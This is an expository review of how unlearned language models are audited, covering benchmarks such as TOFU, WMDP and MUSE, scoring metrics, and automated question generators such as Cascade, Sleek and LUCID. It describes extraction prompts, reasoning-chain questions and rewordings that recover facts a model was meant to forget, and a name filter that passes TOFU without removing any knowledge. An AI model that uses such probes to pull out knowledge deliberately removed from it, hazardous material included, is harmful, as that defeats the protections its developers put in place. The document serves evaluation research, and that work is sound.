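# Automatically generated questions for auditing unlearned language models

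## Unlearning, and why fixed question sets miss what remains

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out some part of what it learned. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the reason is usually privacy or copyright. For example, someone may ask a company to remove their personal details, or a publisher may object to a model that can recite its books. Some developers also want to remove knowledge that could help with building weapons. The cleanest method would be to delete the unwanted text and train the model again from the start. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed more than 180 papers, describes this as impractical for large models, so developers adjust the finished model instead. People usually check whether the adjustment worked by asking the model a fixed list of questions.

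For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors, then trained smaller models on questions and answers about all of them. One of these authors is Nikolai Abilov, whose invented birthplace is Astana, Kazakhstan. If a developer wants a model to forget Abilov but retain what it learned about the others, the material about Abilov is the forget set, the material about the others is the retain set, and the altered model is the unlearned model. Maini and colleagues also trained a model on the retain set alone. This reference model is the standard for real ignorance because it never saw Abilov's name next to Astana, so any answer it gives about his birthplace is a guess.

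An auditor checks the unlearned model by sending it prompts, called probes, such as a question about where Abilov was born. A response that reveals the answer, Astana, is a leak. Residual knowledge is any information from the forget set that probes can still draw out. An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read the replies, but cannot see the weights (the numbers learned in training) or the activations (the numbers the model computes as it reads). Some studies also let the auditor see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which is a considerably stronger form of access.

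### The methods under test

A few unlearning methods recur in the experiments. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each update makes the forget-set text less probable. It has no built-in stopping point, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) note in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that it often makes the model collapse. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget-set text as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model's, with updates that shrink as the gap widens. Its variant SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for answer length.

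To unlearn with task vectors, the developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, records how the weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original weights. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers activations toward a random direction whenever the model reads forget-set text and keeps them near their old values on other text. In the last method, the developer pairs forget-set questions with replies such as "I don't know" and trains the model on the pairs. Maini and colleagues used a hundred versions of that reply.

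### Four question sets from 2024

Between January and July 2024, four groups published question sets that later studies keep using. TOFU, the earliest, has 4,000 questions, 20 for each of its 200 authors, with answers about a sentence long. Its three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 questions. In December 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* still called it the "de facto testbed" for language models.

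WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions, while Qiu and colleagues count 3,668. Li and colleagues reported that their unlearning method, CUT, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where random guessing would score 25%. Later work, including *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), credits them with a method called RMU.

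RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning) covers 200 famous people. Ordinary models can already answer questions about them, so researchers don't have to train the facts in first. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that RWKU has 13,131 questions, while the survey by Qiu and colleagues lists 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items and 2,879 short-answer questions. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024, *MUSE*) split the text into excerpts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had GPT-4 write short-answer questions, each with an answer that appears word for word in its excerpt. A separate test gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original.

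Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% judged success by forget-set and retain-set questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Several of the papers relied only on WMDP, although the WMDP paper warns that doing so "may yield a false sense of model safety".

### How an answer becomes a score

For multiple-choice questions, the tester takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability and counts how many are correct. Free-form answers are harder to score. The most common measure, ROUGE, counts the words that a response shares with a reference answer, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "Nikolai Abilov was born in Astana, Kazakhstan", a response that replaces Astana with Almaty matches six of the seven words in order and scores 0.86 on the recall form of ROUGE, while the reply "Astana" scores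 only 0.14 even though it reveals the fact the model was meant to unlearn.

That weakness explains why a model that doesn't know the answers still scores above zero. Before training on the fictitious authors, the Llama-2-7B model had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on Maini and colleagues' questions. In MUSE, the reference models scored 33.1 out of 100 on the news questions and 28.9 on the books. Models unlearned with plain gradient ascent or plain NPO scored 0.0 on both, well below models that never learned the material, and they also scored 0.0 on the retain set.

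Other measures try to get at meaning. An entailment model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, can check whether the response implies the reference answer. A judge model is a language model that scores whether a response contains the forgotten answer; Qiu and colleagues point out that such judges bring their own biases and work as black boxes. Maini and colleagues took a different route with the truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a right one:

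$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded right answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

They computed this ratio for every forget-set question in both the unlearned model and the reference model, then tested statistically whether the two groups of ratios differ. On the smallest forget set, all four unlearning methods they tried produced models whose ratios differed significantly from the reference model's.

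In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the measures by training 30 models with the TOFU facts and 30 without them, then checking how well each measure separated the two groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, ROUGE scored 0.79 and the truth ratio 0.95. But outside auditors often lack the output probabilities needed to calculate the truth ratio and the reference model needed for the comparison based on it.

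### Suppression and removal

Even a well-measured low score has two possible explanations. Unlearning may have removed the link between Abilov and Astana from the weights, or it may have suppressed the answer, so that the link remains but the model is unlikely to state it in reply to familiar prompts. Training on "I don't know" is an obvious candidate for suppression, since it rewards a refusal whether or not the link is gone. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting" in which the model's top answer becomes wrong but the probability of the right answer doesn't change. Fan and colleagues rounded the weights of an NPO-unlearned model to four bits, a common way to save memory, and its score on the MUSE books it was meant to forget rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Rounding cannot add facts about Harry Potter, so NPO must have been suppressing some ability that the model still had. It is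 less clear how much of that ability was knowledge of the books, because Lee and colleagues' reference model scored close to 30.3 without having been trained on them.

### Three ways a fixed list falls short

A fixed question set can miss a fact simply because no question covers it. An auditor who asks only about Abilov's birthplace won't find out whether the model can still state his father's profession. TOFU has this problem less than most question sets, because its questions are also its training data. MUSE starts from running text. The Harry Potter books contain 1.1 million tokens, or roughly 540 excerpts, and each question covers one short phrase from a randomly chosen excerpt. The procedure doesn't check which facts are left without a question. LUCID, which later introduced a method for writing questions from the deleted text, measures the share of facts that MUSE covers.

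Even a list that includes every fact can miss what a model retains because of how the questions are worded. Maini and colleagues raised the possibility that unlearning changes a model's output only for particular queries and others close to them. A model might then fail to say where Abilov was born but still name him when asked which writer comes from Astana. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised some scores tenfold.

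A developer can also tune an unlearning method, knowingly or not, to the form of the test questions. A model that has stopped completing sentences about a subject may still pick the right option from four. Thaker and colleagues cite this failure in an early attempt to remove Harry Potter from a model. To show how far such tuning can go, they wrote a filter for TOFU, where nearly every question-and-answer pair contains the author's full name. The filter looks for the names in the forget set and, on a match, replaces the output with an apology. It removes no facts from the model. On the three TOFU forget sets it blocked 100%, 100% and 99.7% of the answers, and it left the retain set untouched. The single miss was a pair that used only a last name. The filter would also miss a question that identified Abilov by one of his books, provided the answer left out his name too.

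### Small changes that altered the verdict

The rest of Thaker and colleagues' experiments used ordinary English questions about the benchmark's subject, without searching for clever attacks. In one, they joined two TOFU questions into a single prompt. It asked for an author born in Astana on a certain date (Abilov, from the forget set) and an author born in Accra, Ghana (Adwoa Ampomah, from the retain set). The reference model gave a vague, made-up answer about the first and correctly named the second. A model trained toward refusals declined the whole prompt. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget-set prompts and garbles them before they reach the model, let the combined prompt through, and the model named both authors.

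That leak is one example. For the full set of pairs, the researchers scored only the retain-set half of each response, so the totals show how much usefulness the models lost but little about how often they leaked secrets. Scores for the refusal-trained model and ECO dropped sharply because both tended to refuse everything. The score for gradient ascent, which had looked worse on separate questions, barely changed.

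They also altered the multiple-choice questions that accompany WMDP, replacing one wrong option in harmless retain-set questions with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget data. The original model generally did a little better after the swap. The model unlearned with RMU lost nearly 30% accuracy on college biology and 28% over all subjects, which put it close to guessing. Such a large drop from one irrelevant word looks more like a reaction to vocabulary than the careful removal of knowledge.

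ECO's success on WMDP had a stranger cause. The testing software places a line before each question that names its subject, and the retain-set subjects mostly had the word "college" in their names while the forget-set subjects did not. ECO's classifier had learned to sort on that line. Without it, the classifier was right 37% of the time, worse than chance. (Thaker and colleagues tested the first version of the ECO paper.)

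### What later benchmark studies added

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU in 2025, combining scores for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. SimNPO came first and RMU a close second, but combining the scores differently produced a very different ranking. The forgetting score alone would have been a poor guide. The reference model, which had never seen the data, scored 0.31 on it and SimNPO scored 0.32, while a form of gradient ascent scored 0.97.

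In a study for a February 2027 conference, Fan and colleagues tested how question format changes the measured effect of unlearning. They applied twelve methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asked WMDP questions in both four-option multiple-choice and free-text form. NPO and RMU scored about the same on multiple choice, at 28% and 27%, but differed in free text. An entailment model found the right answer in 70% of the original model's free-text responses, in 16% after RMU, in 2% after NPO, and in 38% after ELM, a method that trains a model to answer as a novice would. A larger entailment model gave nearly the same numbers, and a judge model gave somewhat lower ones in the same order (12% for RMU, 1% for NPO and 31% for ELM), so the gap does not depend on one grader.

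Open questions therefore reveal residual knowledge that multiple choice misses, but their results can also mislead. NPO's reply to one sample question was a single meaningless string, repeated. Fan and colleagues looked at the probabilities and found that NPO had lowered those of all four options and raised those of tokens that make up malformed text. NPO's 2% therefore comes from a model that has trouble answering at all, and an auditor who counted leaks without reading the responses would rate it the best of the three. RMU's 16% is hard to interpret because WMDP has no reference model, so nobody knows how many of those answers a model that never saw the material would have guessed.

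## Rewordings, indirect questions and question chains written in advance

In the simplest automated audit, the auditor generates several questions about each fact in the forget set before the model answers any of them. The auditor can then put the same questions to the original model, the unlearned model and, where one exists, the reference model, which makes comparison easy. However, the auditor can't follow up on a revealing reply, as in an adaptive search.

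### Eleven prompts for each fact

*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests an unlearning method of the same name with a generator of this kind. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and the generator turns each question into 11 prompts of five types, which gives 4,400 responses per model.

| Type | Prompts per fact | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
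| Original | 1 | The TOFU question, unchanged |
| Paraphrase | 1 | The same question in other words, written by a language model |
| Indirect | 3 | An open request to describe the author, with no mention of the fact |
| Clue | 3 | The question with its last quarter blanked out (two prompts), or the whole question with a request for the missing information (one prompt) |
| Extraction | 3 | The whole question, with a request to recover, reproduce or guess the answer |

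Yu and colleagues counted a response as a leak if it contained the text of the correct answer or a known alias. The next table shows the share of responses that leaked and the average ROUGE score. The column for the other four types is calculated from the two rates they report, the extraction rate and the average over all five types.

| Model | Extraction | Other four types | All five types | ROUGE, all five |
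|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.75% | 7.15% | 9.27% | 0.445 |
| SimNPO | 9.42% | 4.37% | 5.38% | 0.414 |
| RMU | 1.50% | 0.40% | 0.62% | 0.288 |
| Reference model | 0.50% | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.304 |
| Cascade | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.043 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.268 |

The original model had trained on all of these answers, yet it leaked in only 9.27% of responses. TOFU's answers are about a sentence long, so a correct reply in slightly different words probably fails the text match, and the indirect prompts can often be answered without the fact. SimNPO's 5.38% is therefore more than half the leak rate this test found in a model that had forgotten nothing.

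The lowest leak counts are so small that an auditor would want to read the leaked responses before ranking the methods. The reference model, which had never seen the answers, leaked in 6 of its 1,200 extraction responses, RMU in 18 and Cascade in 3.

Yu and colleagues take NPO's ROUGE score of 0.268 as a sign that partial recovery is possible even when the leak rate is zero. But the reference model, which had nothing to recover, scored 0.304. Cascade scored far lower because it tends to refuse to answer, which a model never trained on data about the authors would not necessarily do.

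Extraction prompts caused leaks more often than the other question forms, and individual cases show why it helps to try several forms. The models unlearned with RMU and Cascade both declined when asked for the name of an invented author from Seoul, but both gave the name, Tae-ho Park, in reply to an extraction prompt. The original model named Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author from Dhaka, when asked plainly, but answered "Agatha Christie" to the extraction prompt.

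The probes are less diverse than the total of 4,400 responses suggests. Five of the 11 prompts contain the original question word for word and two more contain its first three quarters, so only the paraphrase substantially rewords the question. The three indirect prompts ask about the author rather than the fact, so the same three are used for all 20 questions about that author. The 1,200 responses to indirect prompts therefore come from about 60 different prompts.

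The clue prompts blank out the end of a question, so a model may complete the question instead of answering it. One of Yu and colleagues' examples asks for the name of an author from Taipei "who", and then breaks off. A model could sensibly fill that gap with the author's genre and never give the name.

### Rules for a usable probe

A generator that writes thousands of questions needs to follow a few rules because some of the questions will be bad. A bad question can falsely indicate a leak or hide a real one.

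A rewording has to keep the meaning, which can be difficult, as another of Yu and colleagues' examples shows. The TOFU question gives the Taipei author's birthday as 05/11/1991, and the paraphrase changes this to November 5th. Another TOFU question has the date 06/30/1975, which must put the month first. If both dates follow the same convention, the author was born on May 11 and the paraphrase describes somebody else. A model that failed to answer the paraphrase would then look as though it had forgotten the author, even if it had not.

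The question also needs a single right answer and must not contain that answer. The indirect prompts in Yu and colleagues' test all include the author's full name, so when the forgotten fact is the name itself, a model could be counted as leaking it just for repeating the prompt.

Finally, the model must have known the fact before unlearning. Otherwise a wrong answer afterwards is no evidence that unlearning did anything.

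*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) applied most of these rules automatically. It took fact triples, such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize), from two public databases, Wikidata and ConceptNet. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned each triple into ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank statements. A filter checked these for ambiguity and made sure that the answer didn't appear in the question. Dahal and colleagues then kept only the probes that the models answered correctly before unlearning.

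The rule about single answers also led Dahal and colleagues to base their strictest tests on Wikidata. A Wikidata relation such as "capital of" usually has one answer in each direction. ConceptNet records everyday associations, such as what an object is used for, and many of these have several good answers.

As a further safeguard, only the direct questions were used for unlearning, and all the others were held back for testing. The held-back questions include paraphrases, inverse questions that ask about the fact in reverse, and multi-hop questions that link several facts.

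The results suggest that rewording alone may be a fairly weak test. On the effectiveness score, where higher means more forgetting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions and 0.60 on paraphrases, but only 0.21 on inverse questions, not far above the original model's 0.10. NPO made the model less likely to go from the subject to the answer but did much less to the link from the answer back to the subject, which an auditor who tested only paraphrases would have missed.

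Paraphrasing is still the most common check. For example, in *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) tested their unlearning method on TOFU questions paraphrased by a GPT model. Their method aims to keep a fact forgotten when the weights change slightly. As they point out, this stability doesn't by itself mean that a model will resist prompts designed to recover the fact, so it makes sense to test new wordings separately.

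### Averages and worst cases

Once each fact has several questions, the auditor must decide how to combine the results. Suppose that a judge model gives each response a score $s$ between 0 (no leak) and 1 (full leak). For a forget set $F$ with $N$ wordings of each question, the two obvious choices are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{f,i} \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\max_{i}\, s_{f,i}$$

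The average measures how often a typical wording gets the model to leak a fact. The worst case takes the highest score for each fact and averages these over the facts, so it measures what share of the facts someone could recover by trying every wording on the list. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the worst case equals the attack success rate.

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses the worst result for the forget set, an approach adapted from an earlier protocol by Singh and colleagues. It uses the average for the retain set, because a paraphrase can lead a model to an equally valid answer in different words, and taking the worst result would penalize the model for that.

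The average and worst-case scores can be very far apart. Suppose that each wording of a question leaks with probability 5%, independently of the others. The average score would then be 5%. With 20 wordings, the worst-case score would be the chance that at least one leaks, which is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. With only five wordings it would be 23%, so a worst-case score means little unless the auditor also reports the number of wordings.

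In practice, different wordings of a question are not independent. If 5% of the facts leak under every wording and the others never leak, the average and worst-case scores are both 5%. If every fact leaks under exactly one of its 20 wordings, the average is still 5% but the worst case is 100%. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a model that has kept a few facts from one that has kept all of them but usually suppresses them.

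Taking the worst case across wordings also has a weakness, because errors accumulate. If a judge model wrongly reports a leak in 1% of responses, then over 20 wordings it will flag about 18% of facts that never leaked. Lucky guesses accumulate in the same way, so the reference model needs to be asked the same number of questions.

Yüce and colleagues applied their score to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 400 questions of TOFU's largest forget set. Their final score is the worst result across all paraphrases, with and without retain-set questions and answers placed in front as examples. NPO lowered this score by 48% relative to the original model, SimNPO by 69% and RMU by 87%. Their own method, ATWU, learns which words of a text to unlearn and lowered the score by 95%.

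A measure tied to the original question can be misleading. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer a model needs to be given, along with the question, to complete the rest exactly. On a smaller Llama model, a method called FUNDIAL cut extraction strength from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the 0.04 that ATWU reached. But FUNDIAL lowered the worst-case judge score by only 41%, compared with 84% for ATWU.

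Some of that gap comes from the scoring rather than the wording. Extraction strength requires an exact match, so a model that gets only the last word of an answer wrong scores zero. An auditor who saw only the extraction figures would still have thought the two methods were about equally good.

### Which methods weaken under rewording

In *TULIP* (2026), Kim, Shen and colleagues compared six unlearning methods on the original TOFU questions and the benchmark's own rephrased versions. They ran each method three times on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the forget set of 10 authors. They scored the results with the truth-ratio test from the TOFU paper, which compares the unlearned model with the reference model. A p-value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two, and a value near 0 means they clearly differ.

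| Method | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Scores fell most, in relative terms, for NPO and SimNPO, which lower the probability of particular answers. They fell by a smaller proportion for RMU and TULIP, which change the model's activations. LUNAR also changes activations, steering them toward refusal, but its score fell by more than a third. The score for GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, was already zero and could not fall further.

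Kim and colleagues think that NPO and SimNPO suppress only the words of the original answer. If the model begins its reply differently, it can still give the forgotten fact. In one of their examples, the correct answer is Hina Ameen, the name of an invented geology author from Karachi. The NPO model wrote "HinaAmeen", which a strict text match could miss, and the SimNPO model gave the full name.

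The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.17 for NPO on the original questions and 0.41 for LUNAR, so the drops in their p-values could partly be noise. SimNPO had failed the test before any rewording. A p-value also shows only how confidently a test can separate two models, not how many facts someone could recover.

In Kim and colleagues' paraphrase test, every method's utility score, which measures performance on material the model should keep, also fell by between 0.10 and 0.14. The weights had not changed, so the likely reason is that unfamiliar wordings are harder to answer. Rewording can therefore make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. An auditor can roughly estimate the size of this effect by also asking reworded questions from the retain set.

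### Related text that looks different

All of these tests keep the fact the same and change the question. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what a model may have learned from the forget set beyond its exact contents. If a developer makes a model unlearn a novel, many people would expect the model also to get worse at fan fiction based on that novel. The paper found that, under standard measures, a model could show successful unlearning on the novel and almost none on the fan fiction.

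Proximal Surrogate Generation is a method for testing this more widely. It first trains the model briefly on the forget set and collects text that this makes the model more confident about. The forget set helps to teach this material, even if it doesn't contain it. The method then alters the text to move it away from the forget set in embedding space, where each text is represented as a list of numbers and similar texts are close together. It chooses the alterations using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the text would affect a score. The finished sentences must be fairly natural, learnable from the forget set and far from every sentence in it.

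Jia and colleagues tried this on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with a fantasy novel, toxic comments and biological-weapons texts as the forget sets. They unlearned each set with NPO and RMU, and applied seven common measures to both the forget set and the new text. The two results disagreed in 61.1% of cases, meaning that the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The measures mostly showed less unlearning on the new text.

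How much this matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. If a publisher wants a model to forget a whole fictional world, knowledge that survives in related text is a failure. If the aim is for the model to behave as though it had never seen certain documents, the finding is harder to interpret, because a reference model might also do well on the related text, having learned similar things elsewhere. Jia and colleagues recognise this distinction and say they are studying the broader aim of removing everything the model could have learned from the forget set.

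The method needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor couldn't use it. It also produces passages rather than questions, so it can show that a measure is unreliable but can't identify a particular leaked fact.

### Questions taken from a chain of reasoning

Sleek is a method for writing questions that ask about an unlearned fact in different ways. It needs only a support model, which is a second language model that retains knowledge of the subject, and black-box access to the unlearned model. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the question of where Harry Potter studied.

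The support model first answers a starting question step by step. In the example about Harry Potter, its reasoning includes the statements that Harry is a young wizard, that he learns of his magical heritage at 11, that he attends Hogwarts and that Hogwarts is in Scotland. The support model then writes a question for each statement. A clustering program removes near-duplicate questions, and people expand a list of telltale keywords and discard irrelevant questions. The remaining questions can serve as new starting points, and the process repeats until it produces nothing useful.

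The support model uses its chain of reasoning only to produce the questions that go to the unlearned model. Sinha and colleagues sort these questions into three types. Replies to direct questions state the forgotten fact, replies to indirect questions hint at it, and replies to implied questions allow someone to infer it.

They tested four methods for unlearning Harry Potter and Spider-Man on Llama and Mistral models. Opt-Out mostly produces refusals, WHP is a revised version of the early attempt to remove Harry Potter, and UnStar trains the model on false alternatives, such as Harry attending "Magical Academy". The fourth method was RMU. The table gives the share of forget-set questions that succeeded for the first three.

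| Method, model and subject | Direct | Implied | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Out, Llama, Harry Potter | 62.5% | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| Opt-Out, Llama, Spider-Man | 55% | 32.5% | 35% | 42% |
| Opt-Out, Mistral, Harry Potter | 40% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Opt-Out, Mistral, Spider-Man | 32.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 24% |
| WHP, Llama, Harry Potter | 27.5% | 37.5% | 40% | 34% |
| UnStar, Mistral, Harry Potter | 15% | 17.5% | 0% | 13% |

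According to the abstract, 62.5% of the prompts recovered Harry Potter facts from the Llama model unlearned with WHP. In the results, however, 62.5% is the rate for Opt-Out on direct questions only, and WHP's overall rate is 34%. The percentages are consistent with sets of 100 questions (40 direct, 40 implied and 20 indirect), so the 62.5% would mean that 25 of the 40 direct questions succeeded.

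No type of question works best against every method. Direct questions were the most successful against Opt-Out in all four settings, although models unlearned with Opt-Out refuse most often. Against WHP the order was reversed, and indirect questions did best. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer unlearned the model has good reason to include all three types.

The rates are less reliable, because the scoring counts some replies that aren't leaks. Sinha and colleagues report a 100% failure rate for RMU, but their sample reply to a question about Platform 9¾ is a long string of frogs and birds. That model is broken, and the reply contains nothing about Harry Potter.

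Several of the questions also give the answer away. If the forgotten fact is that Harry went to Hogwarts, a question about what he studied at Hogwarts already contains it, and a keyword search of the reply may find only words repeated from the question. A GPT model grades the replies to the implied questions, awarding a point whenever a reply suggests a connection between the two parts of the fact. When the question names both parts, almost any cooperative reply will earn the point. The filter from Dahal and colleagues, which rejects questions that contain the answer, would have removed many of these questions.

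Some of the replies are still real leaks, which a scorer that treats every refusal as a success would miss. When asked for the name of the school where Harry was sorted, the WHP model replied that it had no information about a school called "Hogwarts", a name that wasn't in the question. Opt-Out's model similarly said that it had no access to information about Harry's "Hogwarts house". Sinha and colleagues describe this second reply as avoiding the word.

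Sleek is also only partly automatic, since people choose the keywords and check the questions. Its questions are limited to topics that come up in the support model's reasoning about the starting question, so if Harry's owl doesn't come up there, Sleek produces no questions about it.

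## LUCID: questions for every fact in the deleted text

LUCID generates its questions from the deleted text, so they don't depend on what a second model happens to bring up. It turns the text into a list of facts and has a language model write several questions about each one. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, applied it to the two MUSE collections, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. An earlier version of the paper, *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025), reports the same results but calls the method HANKER. An auditor needs only black-box access to the model but must have both the forget set and the retain set, which few outsiders would have.

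### From text to questions

LUCID stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is an entity, such as a person or a place, and each link between two nodes is a relation. A link and its two entities make up one fact triple. Suppose a news article in the forget set reports that the Tarvo Botanical Garden has appointed Marta Ilves as its director and that she starts in May.

In the first step, one program splits the article into passages and works out who or what words like "she" refer to. An extraction model then reads each passage and lists the triples it finds. For example, it might produce (Tarvo Botanical Garden, director, Marta Ilves) and (Tarvo Botanical Garden, located in, Tarvo). The same programs build a second graph from the retain set.

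The second step removes every triple that appears in both graphs. If $E_{\text{forget}}$ and $E_{\text{retain}}$ are the two sets of triples, the audit keeps

$$E_{\text{test}} = E_{\text{forget}} \setminus (E_{\text{forget}} \cap E_{\text{retain}})$$

If an article in the retain set also mentions where the garden is, LUCID removes the location triple. It keeps the triple about the new director because no retained article mentions that person.

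In the third step, the language model DeepSeek-V3 receives the remaining triple and its source passage and writes up to five questions with answers. The instructions from Jiang and colleagues allow questions about the second entity, the relation between the two entities, and details that establish the relation. For the invented triple, the questions could cover who directs the garden, what post Ilves holds there and when she starts.

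The start date isn't in the triple. Similarly, in the sample that DeepSeek-V3 received with its instructions, the triple links Lent to the Greek Orthodox Church, but one of the questions is about how long Lent lasts. Such questions can cover facts that the extraction model missed. They can also bring shared facts back into the audit, because the second step compares only triples. If a retained article gave Ilves's start date, LUCID could still generate a question about it.

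The instructions don't specifically call for questions that go from the second entity back to the first, such as "Which garden does Ilves direct?" Dahal and colleagues found that these inverse questions exposed far more of the knowledge remaining in a model unlearned with NPO, so an auditor would benefit from adding them.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted from the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
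| Facts left after removing shared ones | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Questions written | 69,609 | 111,855 |

In both collections about a third of the facts were shared, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 4.1 questions for each of the others.

### How much of the text MUSE covers

Jiang and colleagues used the extracted facts to measure the coverage of MUSE's own questions, 100 for each collection. They counted a fact as covered if both of its entities matched entities in the MUSE questions. By this measure, the questions cover 193 of the extracted News facts (0.78%) and 2,922 of the Books facts (7.11%). Among the facts left after the removal step, they cover 102 News facts (0.60%) and 473 Books facts (1.74%).

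The measure overstates coverage, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because a question can name two entities without asking how they are related. A hundred questions about one fact each can cover at most 100 facts, which is 0.37% of the remaining Books facts. The figure of 1.74% is therefore probably almost five times too high.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the drop for Books from 2,922 facts to 473 as a sign that many MUSE questions test knowledge the model should keep. That is plausible, since the retain set for Books is a fan wiki about the same stories. However, they counted facts rather than questions, and a few questions about major characters could account for much of the drop. Removing a third of the Books facts eliminated only 49 of the graph's 21,523 entities, so the shared facts mostly concern people and places that also appear in other facts.

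MUSE may still give a reasonable estimate of the overall leak rate despite its low coverage. A random sample of 100 questions can estimate a rate to within about ten percentage points, however large the text is. But a sample that small is inadequate when leaks are rare or when someone needs to know which facts remain. If one fact in a thousand leaks, 100 random questions will miss every leak about 90% of the time.

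### Counts and rates

The main claim for LUCID is that it finds far more leaks than MUSE. Before any unlearning, the News model gave 4,688 responses to LUCID's questions that contained every word of the reference answer, compared with 33 for MUSE's. An entailment model found 23,605 cases, compared with 19. Jiang and colleagues describe these as 142-fold and 1,242-fold gains in detection.

But they also asked 696 times as many questions, so the next table gives their counts as percentages of the questions asked. Two of the methods use KL regularization, a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities on the retain set close to the original model's. "NPO + retain" instead combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set.

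| Collection and model | MUSE, ROUGE | LUCID, ROUGE | MUSE, entailment | LUCID, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original model | 33% | 6.7% | 19% | 33.9% |
| News, gradient ascent + KL | 18% | 5.3% | 3% | 31.1% |
| News, NPO + KL | 19% | 5.4% | 6% | 31.0% |
| News, NPO + retain | 27% | 6.4% | 13% | 33.7% |
| News, task vectors | 33% | 7.0% | 10% | 34.2% |
| Books, original model | 25% | 4.2% | 15% | 34.3% |
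| Books, gradient ascent + KL | 6% | 3.1% | 7% | 28.9% |
| Books, NPO + KL | 4% | 3.1% | 8% | 28.9% |
| Books, NPO + retain | 0% | 1.3% | 34% | 16.2% |
| Books, task vectors | 25% | 4.2% | 15% | 34.2% |

The original model was only a fifth as likely to answer a LUCID question about the news correctly as a MUSE question when answers were scored by ROUGE, but 1.8 times as likely when they were scored by entailment. The thousandfold gain therefore comes mostly from the number of questions. The ROUGE rates probably differ partly because MUSE's answers are short phrases copied from the text, while DeepSeek-V3 could word its answers more freely.

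The larger count is still useful because it gives a developer thousands of specific responses to examine, but it counts questions rather than facts. After gradient ascent with KL regularization, 3,702 News questions counted as leaks by ROUGE score. Since each fact has about four questions, these leaks could come from anywhere from roughly 900 facts to nearly four times as many.

The change after unlearning is stronger evidence, since it compares each question set with itself. With gradient ascent plus KL regularization on News, entailment cases fell from 19 to 3 (84%) on MUSE and from 23,605 to 21,650 (8%) on LUCID. An auditor with only the MUSE questions would think the method had removed most of the knowledge, but the LUCID results suggest that it removed very little.

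Some other entailment results are odd enough to cast doubt on the exact size of that gap. With task vectors, the number of entailment cases on MUSE fell by almost half, from 19 to 10, even though the model had apparently forgotten nothing. The ROUGE count stayed at 33, and the average ROUGE score that Lee and colleagues reported for the same method rose slightly, from 63.9 to 66.2.

On Books, Lee and colleagues report an average score of 0.0 for NPO with retain-set training, which means that its replies shared essentially no words with the answers. Yet the entailment model found the right answer in 34 of 100 replies, more than twice as many as for the original model. The entailment model may be unreliable on empty or garbled text.

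The pattern is the same with ROUGE as with entailment, but weaker. For gradient ascent with KL regularization, leaks on News fell by 45% with MUSE's questions and 21% with LUCID's. With only 100 MUSE questions, chance could explain part of that difference. On Books the drops were 76% and 26%, a gap too large for chance to explain. MUSE's questions seem to make this method look more thorough than LUCID's do.

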